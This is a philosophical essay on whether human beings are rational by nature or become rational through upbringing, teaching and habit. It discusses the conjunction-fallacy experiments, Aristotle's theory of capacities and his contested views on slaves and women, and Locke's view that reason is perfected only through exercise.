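# Are human beings rational by nature, or only capable of becoming so?

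## What "rational" and "by nature" mean

An old definition, usually traced to Aristotle, calls the human being a rational animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* lists it among the "traditional slogans", along with the claim that humans are political animals. Philosophers have argued for centuries over what the definition implies, and since the early 1970s psychologists have contributed experiments on how people reason. Much of the disagreement is about facts or values, but some of it arises because "rational" has two meanings in this debate and "by nature" has at least four.

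A study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman brings out the two meanings of "rational". In December 1980, a month after Ronald Reagan won the US presidency, they asked 93 people with no formal training in statistics to rank four events by how likely each was to happen in 1981 (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012, *Rethinking Rationality*). One event was that Reagan would provide federal support for unwed mothers. Another was that he would do so and also cut federal support to local governments. Sixty-eight per cent ranked the combination as more likely than the single event. It cannot be more likely, because the combination happens only if the single event happens too.

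### Irrational and non-rational

Most of us would call that ranking irrational, at least mildly. Nobody would call a stone irrational for rolling into a river, because a stone has no opinions to get wrong. Feser (2023), writing in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, similarly calls dogs and trees non-rational in *The associationist mindset*, and says that only a being with the capacity for reason can be irrational.

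In the classifying sense, a being is rational if it can think, judge and act for reasons at all, and the opposite is non-rational. In the evaluative sense, a person, judgement or choice is rational if it meets some standard of reasoning or choosing well, and the opposite is irrational. McCready-Flora (2011), in *Belief and Rational Cognition in Aristotle*, calls these "constitutive" and "normative" rationality and finds the distinction already at work in Aristotle. When Aristotle denies beliefs to animals, he means that they lack that kind of mental state altogether, so nobody can fault them for having bad ones. His clearest example is weakness of will (in Greek, *akrasia*), which requires acting against one's own better judgement. Aristotle says beasts never do this, because they have only memory and representations of particular things, and no general judgement to act against. De Sousa,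 in *Rational Animals*, goes further and argues that humans differ from animals in their capacity for irrationality, which he thinks depends on language.

The line is harder to draw among animals. McCready-Flora grants that, before any theory, it seems perfectly natural to ascribe beliefs to them, so a stone is a safer contrast with human beings.

Writers on rationality do not always say which sense they mean. In the preface to the second edition of *Rationality*, Jonathan Bennett recalls that he stipulated the word to stand for whatever makes the human mind different in kind from that of other animals on earth, and admits that this has little to do with what people now mean by it. Ralph Wedgwood reports on OUPblog that most philosophers have taken the central notion to be evaluative, so that to think rationally is to think "properly" or "well".

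What counts as evidence depends on which sense of "rational" is meant. Bad answers about Reagan do not refute "The human being is a rational animal" as a classification. If anything, they support it, since only a creature that judges can misjudge. "People reason well by nature" uses the evaluative sense, and the 68 per cent who answered badly are at least a problem for that claim. "People become rational only through upbringing" could use either sense. It may mean that upbringing turns a creature that could not judge into one that can, or that it turns a poor judge into a better one. An experiment in which a statistics course improved people's rankings would support the second reading but would not bear on the first.

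### Four senses of "by nature"

"By nature" is more ambiguous. Mameli and Bateson (2006) quote the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of the related word "innate", which includes both "existing in a person (or organism) from birth" and "belonging to the original or essential constitution". William Paley, a theologian whose views on instinct Darwin opposed, defined an instinct as a propensity "prior to experience and independent of instruction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, 2009). Darwin's theory added descent by natural selection. So a trait might be natural because it is present at birth, because it appears in normal growth without instruction, because it belongs to what it is to be human, or because natural selection shaped it. Four familiar abilities show that a trait can be natural in one of these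 senses but not in another.

Sight is present at birth, though crude. Newborns appear to detect faces, and *How to grow a self* cites evidence that even foetuses prefer face-like patterns. But sight does not help define what a human being is, because natural selection shaped eyes long before there were people, and hawks see better than humans do.

Infants start walking at around a year old without needing lessons, so walking is natural as a stage of growth and as a product of selection, even though it isn't present at birth. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Innate (1)* classes infants' tendencies to attend to faces and to where someone is pointing as innate, although the first emerges early and the second months later.

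Language is also missing at birth, and children learn it without lessons. But they learn it only where other people talk, so "without instruction" does not mean "without other people". Many writers, including the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder in 1772, have treated language as the distinguishing mark of humanity. Scholars still dispute whether natural selection shaped a faculty specifically for language.

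Literacy is not natural to human beings. Writing is a few thousand years old, children need to be taught to read, and for most of history most people could not read, without being any less human. Yet nearly any child can learn to read and no other animal does, so the capacity to become literate may well be natural. Much of the dispute over reason is about whether it resembles language or literacy in this respect.

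These senses are easy to confuse. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* argues that it is highly unreliable to infer that a trait is innate because it is an adaptation, and then that it does not depend on learning because it is innate. Selection can favour a readiness to learn. In the first decades of the twentieth century, some psychologists credited human beings with two instincts and others with as many as 110. In 1921 the social psychologist Luther Lee Bernard complained that his colleagues would call any fixed pattern of action an instinct, whether people had inherited it or acquired it.

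Intuition is also a poor guide, and it seems biased against seeing thinking as innate. In *People's Intuitions About Innateness*, Berent, Platt and Sandoboe (2019) ran eight experiments comparing traits that involve knowledge with traits of sensation, movement and emotion. The more strongly participants associated a trait with "thinking", the less innate they rated it. They did so even when the experimenters presented the traits as innate, and when the traits belonged to birds or imaginary aliens. The impression that reasoning is obviously a product of education is therefore weak evidence that it is.

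### Upbringing, teaching and habituation

People who deny that reason is natural often say it comes "only through cultivation". "Cultivation" can refer to at least three processes, and the claim's meaning depends on which one is meant.

Ordinary upbringing means growing up among people who talk, ask why and give reasons, without anyone setting out to teach. Children learn a first language this way. If reason needs only this kind of upbringing, almost everyone will have it, which is consistent with the idea that reason appears in normal growth without instruction. Only studies of children who grew up without human company could directly test whether reason needs upbringing.

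Teaching is deliberate instruction, as when someone explains long division, or the rule that the Reagan respondents broke, and the pupil learns it. If reason needs teaching, then adults whom nobody has taught, in school or elsewhere, should lack it. Researchers can test this bold claim.

Habituation means acquiring a stable disposition by repeatedly doing what it disposes one to do, as a person becomes punctual by turning up on time. It depends on the learner's own practice. A student may know the probability rule, pass the examination and still never think of the rule outside the classroom, because the student lacks the habit of applying it. If reason needs habituation, people may be well taught without becoming rational, or become rational without being taught. A settled habit can operate as smoothly as anything inborn, and philosophers call such abilities "second nature". Bernard's colleagues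 presumably mistook some of them for instincts.

### The standards for judging reasoning

Calling the Reagan ranking irrational presupposes a standard. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) distinguish between describing how people reason, saying how they ought to reason, and measuring the gap between the two. Psychologists who measure the gap rarely spell out their standard. Samuels and colleagues think these psychologists most plausibly assume what the philosopher Edward Stein named the Standard Picture, which holds that reasoning well means following principles based on logic, probability theory and decision theory (the theory of choice among options).

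The argument "If it rained, the street is wet; it rained; so the street is wet" is valid because no situation makes both premises true and the conclusion false. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is invalid, even if it did rain, because a burst pipe could also have made the street wet.

Probability theory supplies the rule for the Reagan case. For any events A and B, the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. No probability is greater than 1, so

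P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Suppose the chance of federal support for unwed mothers is 0.2, and the chance of cuts to local government if that support comes is 0.9. The chance of both is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. However likely the cuts are, the chance of both can't be higher than the chance of federal support alone.

In decision theory, a rational person chooses consistently. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for juice, ending up with the juice again and three pence poorer. Consistency also requires making the same choice when the same options are described differently, for example when a plan that saves 200 of 600 patients is described as one under which 400 die.

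Samuels and colleagues credit the Standard Picture with being reasonably precise and with capturing the intuition that the norms of reason apply to every thinker everywhere. They concede, however, that it is often far from clear how to apply the formal theories to a given problem. Some psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer, prefer to judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. The Standard Picture also gives little guidance on what to want. A man who consistently prefers ruin to health breaks none of the rules above, though Aristotle, for one, thought good reasoning required more than following such rules.

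### Competence and performance

All healthy adult native speakers occasionally make slips such as saying "par cark" for "car park", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Making such a slip does not mean that the speaker doesn't know the words. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky gave this contrast its standard terms. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the actual use of language in concrete situations. Competence is mostly tacit, since speakers follow rules that they cannot state and may describe wrongly if asked. Because ordinary talk is full of false starts and changes of plan, linguists have to infer from performance the system that the speaker has mastered.

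Competence can exceed performance even without a slip of the tongue. "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing" sounds like gibberish, but Samuels and colleagues suggest that English grammar may allow it. It means that what you could buy in Germany for the price of the thing he wanted was amazing. If so, the sentence is hard to understand because our short-term memory is limited, not because it is ungrammatical.

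Competence is more than the capacity a newborn has. A newborn can learn English but has not mastered any of it, whereas the driver has.

Some theorists apply the distinction between competence and performance to reasoning. They hypothesize that each person has tacitly mastered a set of principles for drawing inferences, and that fatigue, drink or a wandering mind can keep the person from applying them in a particular judgement. A wrong answer may then be a performance error, like saying "par cark" for "car park", or the person may never have had the right principle. Samuels and colleagues point out a limit to the analogy: people with different grammars speak different languages and neither is mistaken, but when people have different principles of reasoning, it makes sense to ask whose are better.

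Samuels and Stich (2015), in *Irrationality*, report that contemporary defenders of human rationality take "human beings are rational" to mean that normal people have tacit knowledge of the correct principles. This gives the old definition a new and riskier meaning, because it is now an evaluative claim that experiments might count against. Feser's claim that humans have the capacity for reason by nature is a classifying one. Anyone who uses the Reagan questionnaire to refute "Aristotle" needs to say which claim they are targeting.

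### The positions and the questions that divide them

Aristotle held that reason belongs to human nature as a capacity, which growth, teaching and habit must complete. John Locke, Jonathan Swift and Immanuel Kant held, in different ways, that people begin with the mere capacity and earn the name "rational" by using it. McLear's *Rationality* (2022) starts from Kant's formula that an animal endowed with the capacity of reason "can make out of himself a rational animal". The contemporary philosophers Matthew Boyle and John McDowell think the question needs reframing, because reason changes what perceiving and wanting are in the creature that has it, rather than adding one more power to an animal mind.

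Tversky, Kahneman and the psychologists who followed them found that ordinary people depart from logic and probability theory in predictable ways, and some of those psychologists concluded that human competence itself is at fault. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied that no experiment could show this. Stein, in *Without Good Reason*, concludes that only empirical research can settle how rational people are. Gigerenzer and his allies answer that people reason well when a problem comes in a form that suits the mind.

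Part of this disagreement is about standards and definitions, which data can't settle. The rest is about facts. One question is whether people err because they lack the ability, because they lack knowledge they could have been taught, or because they have both and fail to use them. Another is whether adults and children without schooling reason much as graduates do. A third is whether teaching changes how people think in general or only how they handle the kind of problem they practised on.

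## Aristotle: a natural capacity completed by teaching and habit

Aristotle (384–322 BC) discusses human rationality across works on the soul, ethics, politics and metaphysics, rather than in a single treatise. His view depends throughout on the difference between having a capacity and using it. He draws this distinction most carefully in *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul.

### Three ways of being a knower

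In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which we call a person "a knower". A newborn girl who can't yet speak is a knower in the first sense, because she belongs to a kind of animal that can come to know things. By the age of ten she has learned grammar, which for a Greek of Aristotle's time meant chiefly reading and writing. She is then a knower in a second, fuller sense, because she can use what she has learned whenever she wishes, as long as nothing external prevents her. Aristotle thinks she is a knower in the strict sense only when she is using that knowledge, as when she looks at a mark on a wall and recognises it as the letter A.

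The newborn has a natural capacity, the ten-year-old has an acquired one, and the girl looking at the wall is exercising it. Many accounts of Aristotle call the two capacities "first" and "second" potentiality. De Haas (2018), in *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, points out that ancient commentators worked out this scheme after Aristotle's time. Aristotle called the soul an actuality "of the first kind", but he never formulated the whole series, and he may have had reason not to. In a work on the generation of animals he says that a sleeping geometer is further from doing geometry than a waking one, and that a waking one is further from it than one at work. So even an acquired capacity can be nearer to use or further from it. When Myrto has a fever, for example, she still knows her letters but can't use them until she recovers.

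To learn her letters, Myrto needs someone who already knows them, and she has to pass from not knowing to knowing many times. Once she has learned them, she can recognise the A on the wall without a teacher, as long as she wants to read and the letter is in front of her. Aristotle says that we shouldn't use the word "teaching" for whatever brings a person from having knowledge to using it. Using her knowledge doesn't alter her, just as building doesn't alter a builder.

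In an ordinary alteration, one quality replaces another, as heat replaces cold when water warms. Aristotle says that learning is either not an alteration at all or a special kind of alteration, a change towards a thing's "dispositions and nature". Bowin (2012), in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, takes this to mean that learners acquire something natural to their kind while keeping the ability that made the learning possible.

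In the same chapter, however, Aristotle says that the learner changes from a contrary state, which sounds very much like heat replacing cold. Myles Burnyeat, another scholar of ancient philosophy, suggested that the same event can be described either as a passage from ignorance to knowledge or as a passage from potential knower to actual knower. Bowin objects that every change needs a start and a finish that are opposed, so if Burnyeat's second description removed the opposition, it would not describe a change. Bowin turns instead to Philoponus, a commentator of the sixth century AD, who distinguished a pupil with no opinion on a matter from a pupil with a false one. Only false opinion is the contrary of knowledge, so the pupil with no opinion loses nothing by being taught, while the misinformed pupil has something to give up. Aristotle may not have had exactly this in mind, though Bowin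 finds him separating the same two kinds of ignorance in his logical works. The distinction is useful in any case, because Aristotle's doubts about what argument can achieve mostly concern people who have something to give up.

Aristotle counts people as knowers even when they are not using their knowledge. The Megarians, a rival school, held that a thing has a power only while it is acting. Aristotle replies in the *Metaphysics* that, on this view, a person with good eyes would go blind several times a day, and a builder would lose his art whenever he stopped building and somehow regain it when he started again, without relearning it.

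This seems a good argument, and it implies that people who are asleep, drunk or talking nonsense are still rational in the classifying sense. It doesn't help much with the newborn, who hasn't learned anything that she could be leaving unused. Her claim to be called rational rests on what she can become, which makes it weaker but not empty, because Myrto can be taught to read and a kitten can't.

### The function argument

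In Book I, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that if reason belongs to human nature, then a good human life is one in which a person reasons well. He makes this argument while trying to say what happiness is. The Greek word, *eudaimonia*, means something closer to living well than to feeling cheerful.

1. For anything that has a function, in the sense of a characteristic work, its good lies in doing that work well. The good of a flute-player, as a flute-player, lies in playing well.
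2. Human beings have a function. Aristotle supports this mostly with questions. Carpenters and tanners have their work, and eyes, hands and feet have theirs, so would a human being as such have none?
3. The human function must be peculiar to human beings. That rules out growth and nourishment, which plants share, and perception, which the horse and the ox share. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
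4. "Life" here means activity. A person can have reason and be asleep, and nobody would call that the human work.
5. A lyre-player and a good lyre-player do the same kind of thing, and the good one does it well. So a good human being does well what human beings do. Doing something well means doing it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
6. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. If there are several virtues, it accords with the best and most complete. Aristotle adds that it needs a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer.

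Aristotle divides the part of the soul "that has reason" in two. One part thinks, and the other, the seat of desire, has reason only in that it can listen to the thinking part and obey it, as a child listens to a father.

The second premise looks weak as it stands. A carpenter's function depends on what other people want from carpenters, and a foot's on what the rest of the body needs, but a whole human being is neither a tradesman nor an organ. Aristotle has a better ground for the premise in *De Anima*, where he treats a living thing's soul as the organisation that makes it the kind of living thing it is. An eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, like a painted one. On this view, the function of a human being is whatever living as a human consists in, and nobody needs to have assigned it.

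Critics have objected more to the third premise. A power that only we have need not settle what is good for us. Human beings are, as far as anyone knows, the only animals that gamble or forge banknotes, but nobody concludes from this that the good life consists in forging well. Sleep and food are part of a good life although every animal needs them. For Aristotle, reason is at most peculiar to us among mortal animals, since he says in Book X that the gods contemplate.

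A defender can answer that Aristotle is looking for the activity that organises a human life, and uses what is peculiar to humans only as a way of finding it. In *De Anima* he compares souls to geometrical figures. Just as the triangle is present potentially in the square, the power of nourishment is present in animals that also perceive. The higher power incorporates the lower, so human beings eat, as oxen do, but they also ask whether they ought to eat this, or now, or in front of a guest who has nothing. The contemporary philosopher Matthew Boyle has built a theory of mind on this reading. Forgery then does not compete with reason as the human function, because the forger is reasoning, though for a bad purpose.

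I think this answer explains why reason should come ahead of the other traits peculiar to humans. It does less to show that being a good specimen of one's kind makes one's life good for oneself, since a good lyre-player may be miserable. Aristotle could reply that a person can give up the lyre but can't give up being human, but someone who would rather be comfortable than wise will need a further reason. So the function argument supports the claim that reason marks out the human way of living better than it supports the claim that reasoning well makes us happy.

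### Sight, building and medicine

Aristotle calls any excellence of the soul a virtue, so wisdom is a virtue as much as courage is. In Book II, chapter 1 of the Nicomachean Ethics, he says that virtue of thought arises and grows mainly through teaching, and so takes experience and time, while virtue of character comes from habit. Neither comes to us by nature. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it up ten thousand times would not train it to rise, but habit does change people. Yet virtue is not contrary to our nature either, because nature fits us to receive it and habit completes it.

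Aristotle contrasts the virtues with the senses. We don't acquire sight by seeing often; we have it first and then use it. But we acquire virtues and crafts by practising them, so people become builders by building and brave by doing brave things. Three chapters later, he answers the objection that this is circular because only someone already brave could do brave things. A pupil can write something grammatical by chance or because somebody tells him what to write, but he is a grammarian only when he does it from his own knowledge. Virtue of character requires more, because the agent must not only know what he is doing but also choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. A child can do the right thing at a parent's prompting long before she meets any of these conditions.

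Is reason more like sight or more like building? In *De Anima* Aristotle says that an animal at birth already has perception in the way that an educated person has knowledge. A newborn can already see in the sense that a ten-year-old who has learned to read can read. In *Metaphysics* IX.5 he distinguishes innate powers, like the senses, from those that come by practice, like flute-playing, or by learning, like the arts. Powers gained by practice or learning require prior exercise. Knowledge of grammar or medicine clearly belongs with the crafts.

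The bare ability to think and judge is harder to classify. Aristotle does not list it among the things children get from lessons. In Book VII of the *Politics*, he says that children have anger, wishing and desire from birth, while reason and understanding develop as they grow older. This suggests that the ability comes with age, as an adult's strength does. On the most natural reading, then, the ability to reason at all comes by nature, as sight does, but later, while reasoning well resembles a craft. Aristotle does not work out how much the growing child depends on other people for the bare ability.

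Aristotle remarks that playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, and that otherwise there would be no need of teachers. If the comparison with crafts holds, practice in reasoning could presumably make someone worse at it.

In *Metaphysics* IX.2, Aristotle gives a deeper explanation of why having reason does not guarantee using it well. He separates powers that involve reason from powers that don't. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease. A doctor's power consists in understanding health, and anyone who understands health also understands its absence, so the same knowledge lets him cure a patient or make the patient ill.

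A power to produce opposite effects can't act automatically whenever the occasion arises, or a doctor would cure and sicken the same patient at once. Fire burns dry wood on contact, but a builder, as Thomas Aquinas notes in his commentary on the passage, need not build even when the materials are at hand. Something else has to determine which effect the power produces, and Aristotle says in chapter 5 that it is desire or choice. He also observes that a person can do something without doing it well, which is true of reasoning too.

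De Haas describes a parallel in the *Ethics* between cleverness and practical wisdom, which are easy to confuse. Cleverness is the ability to find the means to any goal, good or bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness and also the right goals, which come from virtue of character. Children and animals can have something like courage or self-control by nature, but Aristotle thinks it does harm without thought to guide it, just as a powerful body that moves without sight falls heavily. A person may also have both the knowledge and the right opinion and still fail to use them. Aristotle compares the weak-willed man, who acts against what he knows, to a drunk or an actor, who can say the right words without their affecting what he does.

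Trott (2012), in *The Human Animal*, adds that a power for opposites has a limit. People can reason their way to good or bad ends, but their reason doesn't include the capacity to be other than rational. On Trott's reading, someone whose judgement pleasure has corrupted wants the wrong things, but this doesn't make her less rational or less responsible for wanting them. This is right if "rational" has its classifying sense, which is the sense Trott needs. In the evaluative sense, the corrupted person is plainly worse off, as Aristotle says at length.

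### What nature aims at, and why argument often fails

Aristotle also uses the word "nature" in a different sense from the usual modern one. In Book I, chapter 2 of the *Politics*, he says that the nature of a thing is what it is when fully developed, whether the thing is a man, a horse or a family. The city is natural in this sense. He says that all human beings have a social instinct, and yet that the man who first founded a city was the greatest of benefactors. So something can be natural and still need someone to bring it about.

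Paley's definition of instinct leaves out whatever depends on instruction, so it would exclude grammar from human nature. Aristotle can include grammar because in *De Anima* he describes learning as a change towards a thing's own nature. The claims that people are rational by nature and that they become rational through cultivation are mostly compatible if "by nature" has Aristotle's meaning, but they conflict if it has Paley's. This is one reason why modern readers who quote Aristotle on the rational animal can misunderstand each other.

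Book VII of the *Politics* turns this into a programme for lawgivers. Aristotle says in chapter 13 that people become good through nature, habit and reason. One must by nature be a human being, with a certain character of body and soul. Other animals live mostly by nature and in small ways by habit, and only human beings have reason as well. Habit can turn some natural gifts to good or to bad. Nature, habit and reason ought to agree, but they don't always, and people do many things against habit and nature when reason persuades them that they should.

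In chapter 15, Aristotle says that reason is the natural goal of human development but that desire appears first. Educators should therefore care for the body first, for the sake of the soul, and then train the appetites, for the sake of reason. He warns that reason can be mistaken about the best life and that habit can mislead people just as badly.

A sceptic may ask how anyone can tell development from mere change, since a child who becomes an accomplished liar has developed as much as one who becomes honest. Aristotle says that we should look for nature's intentions in things that are in good condition, not in corrupt ones, but this helps only if we already know what good condition is. He uses the function argument to find out, so any doubts about that argument apply here too. Because his standard is good condition, counting how many people become rational won't refute him. Most acorns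 never become oaks, but growing into an oak is still the natural development of an acorn.

Aristotle had a low opinion of how most people turn out. In the last chapter of the *Ethics* (X.9), he says that arguments are not enough to make people good, though they can encourage young people who already love what is noble. Most people, he says, obey fear rather than shame, and avoid bad acts because of the punishment. They have no idea of the pleasure in what is noble because they have never tasted it. Someone who lives as passion directs won't listen to an argument against his way of life, and won't understand it if he does. Habit must first prepare the student for teaching, as soil is prepared for seed.

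Aristotle therefore thinks that most people need good laws, in childhood and afterwards, to give them the habits that argument can't. Elsewhere he compares people who take refuge in ethical theory to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but do nothing he orders. For the same reason, he doubts that people who are young in years or in character should attend lectures on politics.

Philoponus's distinction between the pupil with no opinion and the pupil with a false one also applies to character. A person with no settled character is like the pupil with no opinion. A badly habituated person is like the pupil with a false opinion, but worse off, because he has to lose a set of pleasures as well as a belief. Aristotle says it is "hard, if not impossible" to remove such traits by argument. This isn't quite consistent with his remark that reason persuades people to act against habit, unless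 he means that it sometimes persuades some people. He relied only on his own observation of Athenian life, but psychologists have since run experiments on how far training changes the way people think.

Aristotle thinks that most people have reason, that few use it well, and that better upbringing would produce more who do. The 68 per cent who misjudged the Reagan question would not have surprised him. People whom no upbringing or teaching could ever bring to weigh reasons and choose by them are a problem for his view, and in Book I of the *Politics* he says that there is a whole class of them.

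### Slaves, women and children

Chapter 13 of that book of the *Politics* concerns the rule of the head of a household over everyone else in it. Aristotle says that slaves, women and children all have the parts of the soul, but have them differently. In his view, the slave lacks the power to deliberate altogether, the woman has it "without authority", and the child has it in an incomplete form, so each needs a different kind of ruling.

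Aristotle's view of children fits his theory. They have a natural capacity to deliberate that has yet to develop, and until it does, parents and lawmakers do some of their deliberating for them.

Aristotle's remark about women is obscure because "without authority" could mean two things. It could mean that a woman's deliberation does not govern her own desires, which would be a claim about her soul, or that the men around her ignore it, which was often true in Athens but is no evidence of what she can do. If he meant the first, nothing in his general account of reason supports it. Myrto learned to read by the same steps as her brother would, starting from the capacity she had as a human being.

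The hardest case is Aristotle's "slave by nature", who shares in reason enough to apprehend it but not enough to have it. The lower animals can't even apprehend reason, and follow their instincts. Aristotle doesn't think everyone who is in fact a slave is a slave by nature, since he concedes in chapter 6 that war makes slaves of people who don't deserve it.

Parts of the theory do make room for such a person. The desiring part of the soul has reason only in the sense of obeying it, so Aristotle can describe the natural slave as related to a master in the way desire is related to thought. His biology also allows for inborn differences. De Haas reports that Aristotle traced differences in natural character to food and the blend of elements in the body, and thought Greeks better placed to become virtuous than northern Europeans or Asians. Finally, the claim that human beings can reason allows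 for individuals who cannot, just as the claim that dogs can see allows for blind dogs.

But a blind dog is a defective dog, and nobody says that blindness is good and right for it. Aristotle says that slavery is expedient and right for natural slaves, and he treats them as a permanent part of the household. He also says in Book VII that human beings, and only they, have reason. If natural slaves are human, they should have at least the natural capacity for reason. If they lack it, it's not clear why he calls them human beings, as he does when he defines a slave as a human being who is also a possession.

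His own examples make the problem worse. In chapter 7 Aristotle mentions a man in Syracuse who earned money by teaching slaves their duties, and adds that such teaching could extend to cookery. In the *Metaphysics* he counts all the productive arts, which include cookery, as rational powers. These can produce opposite results, and only desire or choice can direct them, so a cook who knows how to make a good dinner also knows how to spoil one. A defender could say that the slave merely carries out what the master has chosen. Aristotle does say that the master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to do, but this still means that the slave is the one who knows how to cook.

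On Aristotle's principles, nobody can infer from the behaviour of slaves that nature left them without the ability to deliberate. He holds that we get the excellences by exercising them, and that it makes "all the difference" which habits we form from our youth. Someone whom others have ordered about since childhood has had no practice in deliberating, which would explain why he does not plan his own life as an adult. Aristotle also admits that nature often fails to match bodies to souls, so that some slaves have the bodies of free men, and that one cannot see the beauty of a soul.

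Scholars disagree about how much of this belongs to the theory. Trott cites Richard Kraut and Judith Swanson for the view that nature amounts to necessity in Aristotle's practical works. If they are right, a person's place in the household could be fixed by necessity, and chapter 13 would be an application of the theory. Trott contrasts them with Jill Frank, who argues that this reading is mistaken and that, for Aristotle, who people are depends on what they do.

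Trott sides with Frank. She reads nature in Aristotle as an inner source of movement towards an end, and holds that every human being, simply by being human, has reason as both that source and that end. On this reading, nobody can sort people into more and less human by how much reason they show. She grants that scholars generally agree that Aristotle did not think women could fully achieve the human end, and she uses the feminine pronoun throughout partly to show that he was wrong.

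Trott and Frank have the better case about what Aristotle's theory implies, though probably not about what he himself thought. He evidently believed what he wrote in chapter 13. But to reach that view from *De Anima* and the *Ethics*, he has to add a factual claim, that some people are born unable to deliberate and no upbringing can change this. Given his own account of how abilities develop, the way to test that claim would have been to give a slave's child a citizen's upbringing.

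## Locke, Swift and Kant: rational only through exercise

In *Of the Conduct of the Understanding*, the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) compared brothers from the same poor country family. He wrote that a child who has the luck to get an education and see the world becomes far abler than the brothers who stay at home. Locke thought he would have been no better than they were if he had stayed too. Locke had planned the work as a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, and it came out in 1706, after his death.

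Aristotle could accept this story as it stands. Unlike him, Locke concluded from such cases that the brothers do not yet deserve to be called rational.

### Locke: as far as practice has gone

Locke writes in section 6 that we all call ourselves reasonable creatures because we are born to be reasonable if we please. But nature gives us only "the seeds" of reason. We become rational by "use and exercise only", and we are rational "no further than industry and application has carried us". This is the achievement view, that people are born capable of reason but are rational only as far as they have exercised it.

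On this view a man can be rational about one subject and not about another. Locke had noticed men who were sharp at making a bargain but seemed "perfectly stupid" in a discussion of religion. Such a man is naturally capable of reasoning about religion, and perhaps will do so in a year's time, but Locke won't call him rational on that subject until he does. Locke knew this would sound insulting. People regard being rational as part of their dignity, so they assume that anyone who is reasonable in one thing is reasonable in all.

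Locke compares training the mind to training the body. A dancing-master's legs and a musician's fingers make difficult movements as if by nature, but neither man could do the other's part. Locke thinks it would be ridiculous to try to make a fine dancer of a country hedger past fifty. He expects little more success from trying to make a man of that age reason well by giving him the best rules of logic.

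Locke's harshest example is the day-labourer who has never thought about anything beyond the spade and the plough. On other subjects, Locke says, he is hardly more capable of reasoning than "a perfect natural", a phrase of the time for someone born with a severe mental disability. Most men reason from one or two maxims, for example that their party's leaders are good men and so its doctrines are true. A man who is shown that his maxim is unsafe will agree, then use it again at the next opportunity. Locke thinks such people fail to use better principles "because they cannot", not out of bad faith. With few exceptions, they cannot because nobody accustomed them, when young, to following a long argument back to where it starts.

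The evidence for this is thin. Locke ranks village labourers below country tradesmen, and tradesmen below the porters and cobblers of great cities, and attributes the difference to the range of people and ideas each group meets. But he only assumes that they all began with equal abilities, and abler villagers may have been more likely to move to the city. The countryman's children are a better comparison because they share parents and a home, though the child who gets an education may be the one who showed promise. Locke also grants that some people have natural gifts that others could never match through effort. His examples make it plausible that practice matters a great deal, but they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

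Locke attributes poor reasoning to lack of practice, so he recommends practice from an early age. He wants pupils to get used to seeing how ideas connect and following those connections in order. He thinks mathematics teaches this best, and would have everyone with the time and opportunity learn it, less to make them mathematicians than "to make them reasonable creatures".

The proof that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles shows the kind of training Locke means. It starts with a line drawn through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angle between this line and the triangle's left side equals the bottom-left angle, because alternate angles between parallel lines are equal. The angle between the line and the right side equals the bottom-right angle for the same reason. The three angles at the top corner therefore equal the triangle's three angles, and together they make a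 straight line, which is two right angles. Each step is easy, but few people can see the conclusion without taking the steps in order. Locke says that young pupils would get stuck for a long time on a step in a demonstration, even though they were trying. Adult beginners get stuck too, and afterwards wonder what the difficulty was.

Locke hoped this training would show a man who is pleased with his own understanding that it can fail him in plain matters, and teach him to set aside whatever has no bearing on the question. He could then reason in the same way about other subjects, but he would need to adjust for probability. A single chain of steps settles a question in geometry, but where there is only probability he must examine and weigh the arguments on both sides, just as a merchant can't balance an account from one entry. Locke also recommended reading widely and talking to people unlike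 oneself, because he thought our inferences seldom mislead us and we usually go wrong by leaving out something relevant.

Locke's diagnosis gives some reason to doubt his remedy. If a man can reason well about bargains and not at all about religion, then skill in one kind of reasoning does not automatically carry over to another, and it isn't obvious why geometry should be an exception. Locke could answer that bargaining teaches only a trade, whereas geometry shows every step, so the learner picks up the form of a good argument as well as its subject. That is a guess about how minds work, and psychologists have since tested guesses of this kind.

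### Locke on growing up

In section 61 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke seems to say something different. He writes that we are "born free, as we are born rational", but adds that newborns cannot yet exercise either freedom or reason, and that age brings both.

Locke was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who had based the power of kings on the power of fathers. Locke replied that a father's power is temporary. In his view, to be free is to direct one's own actions within the bounds of a law. A small child can't yet know the law, so parents must govern until the child can reason. After that, father and son are equally free. English law set the usual age at twenty-one. Locke says in section 60 that people who never gain enough reason, such as "lunatics and idiots", stay under the government of others.

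The *Second Treatise* treats nearly every adult as rational simply through growing up, while the *Conduct* makes rationality depend on effort and holds that most adults have not got far. The two books are consistent if they set different thresholds for being rational. In the *Second Treatise*, a free man needs only enough reason to know the law and keep it. In the *Conduct*, Locke concedes that everyone reasons in his private affairs well enough "to denominate him reasonable". He says that working people can think rightly about their daily employment, and that denying this would put them on a level with the brutes. He thinks they can also use their Sundays to understand their religion. He points to Protestant peasants in France, who were poorer than English labourers and yet, he believed, understood their religion better than people of higher rank in England did.

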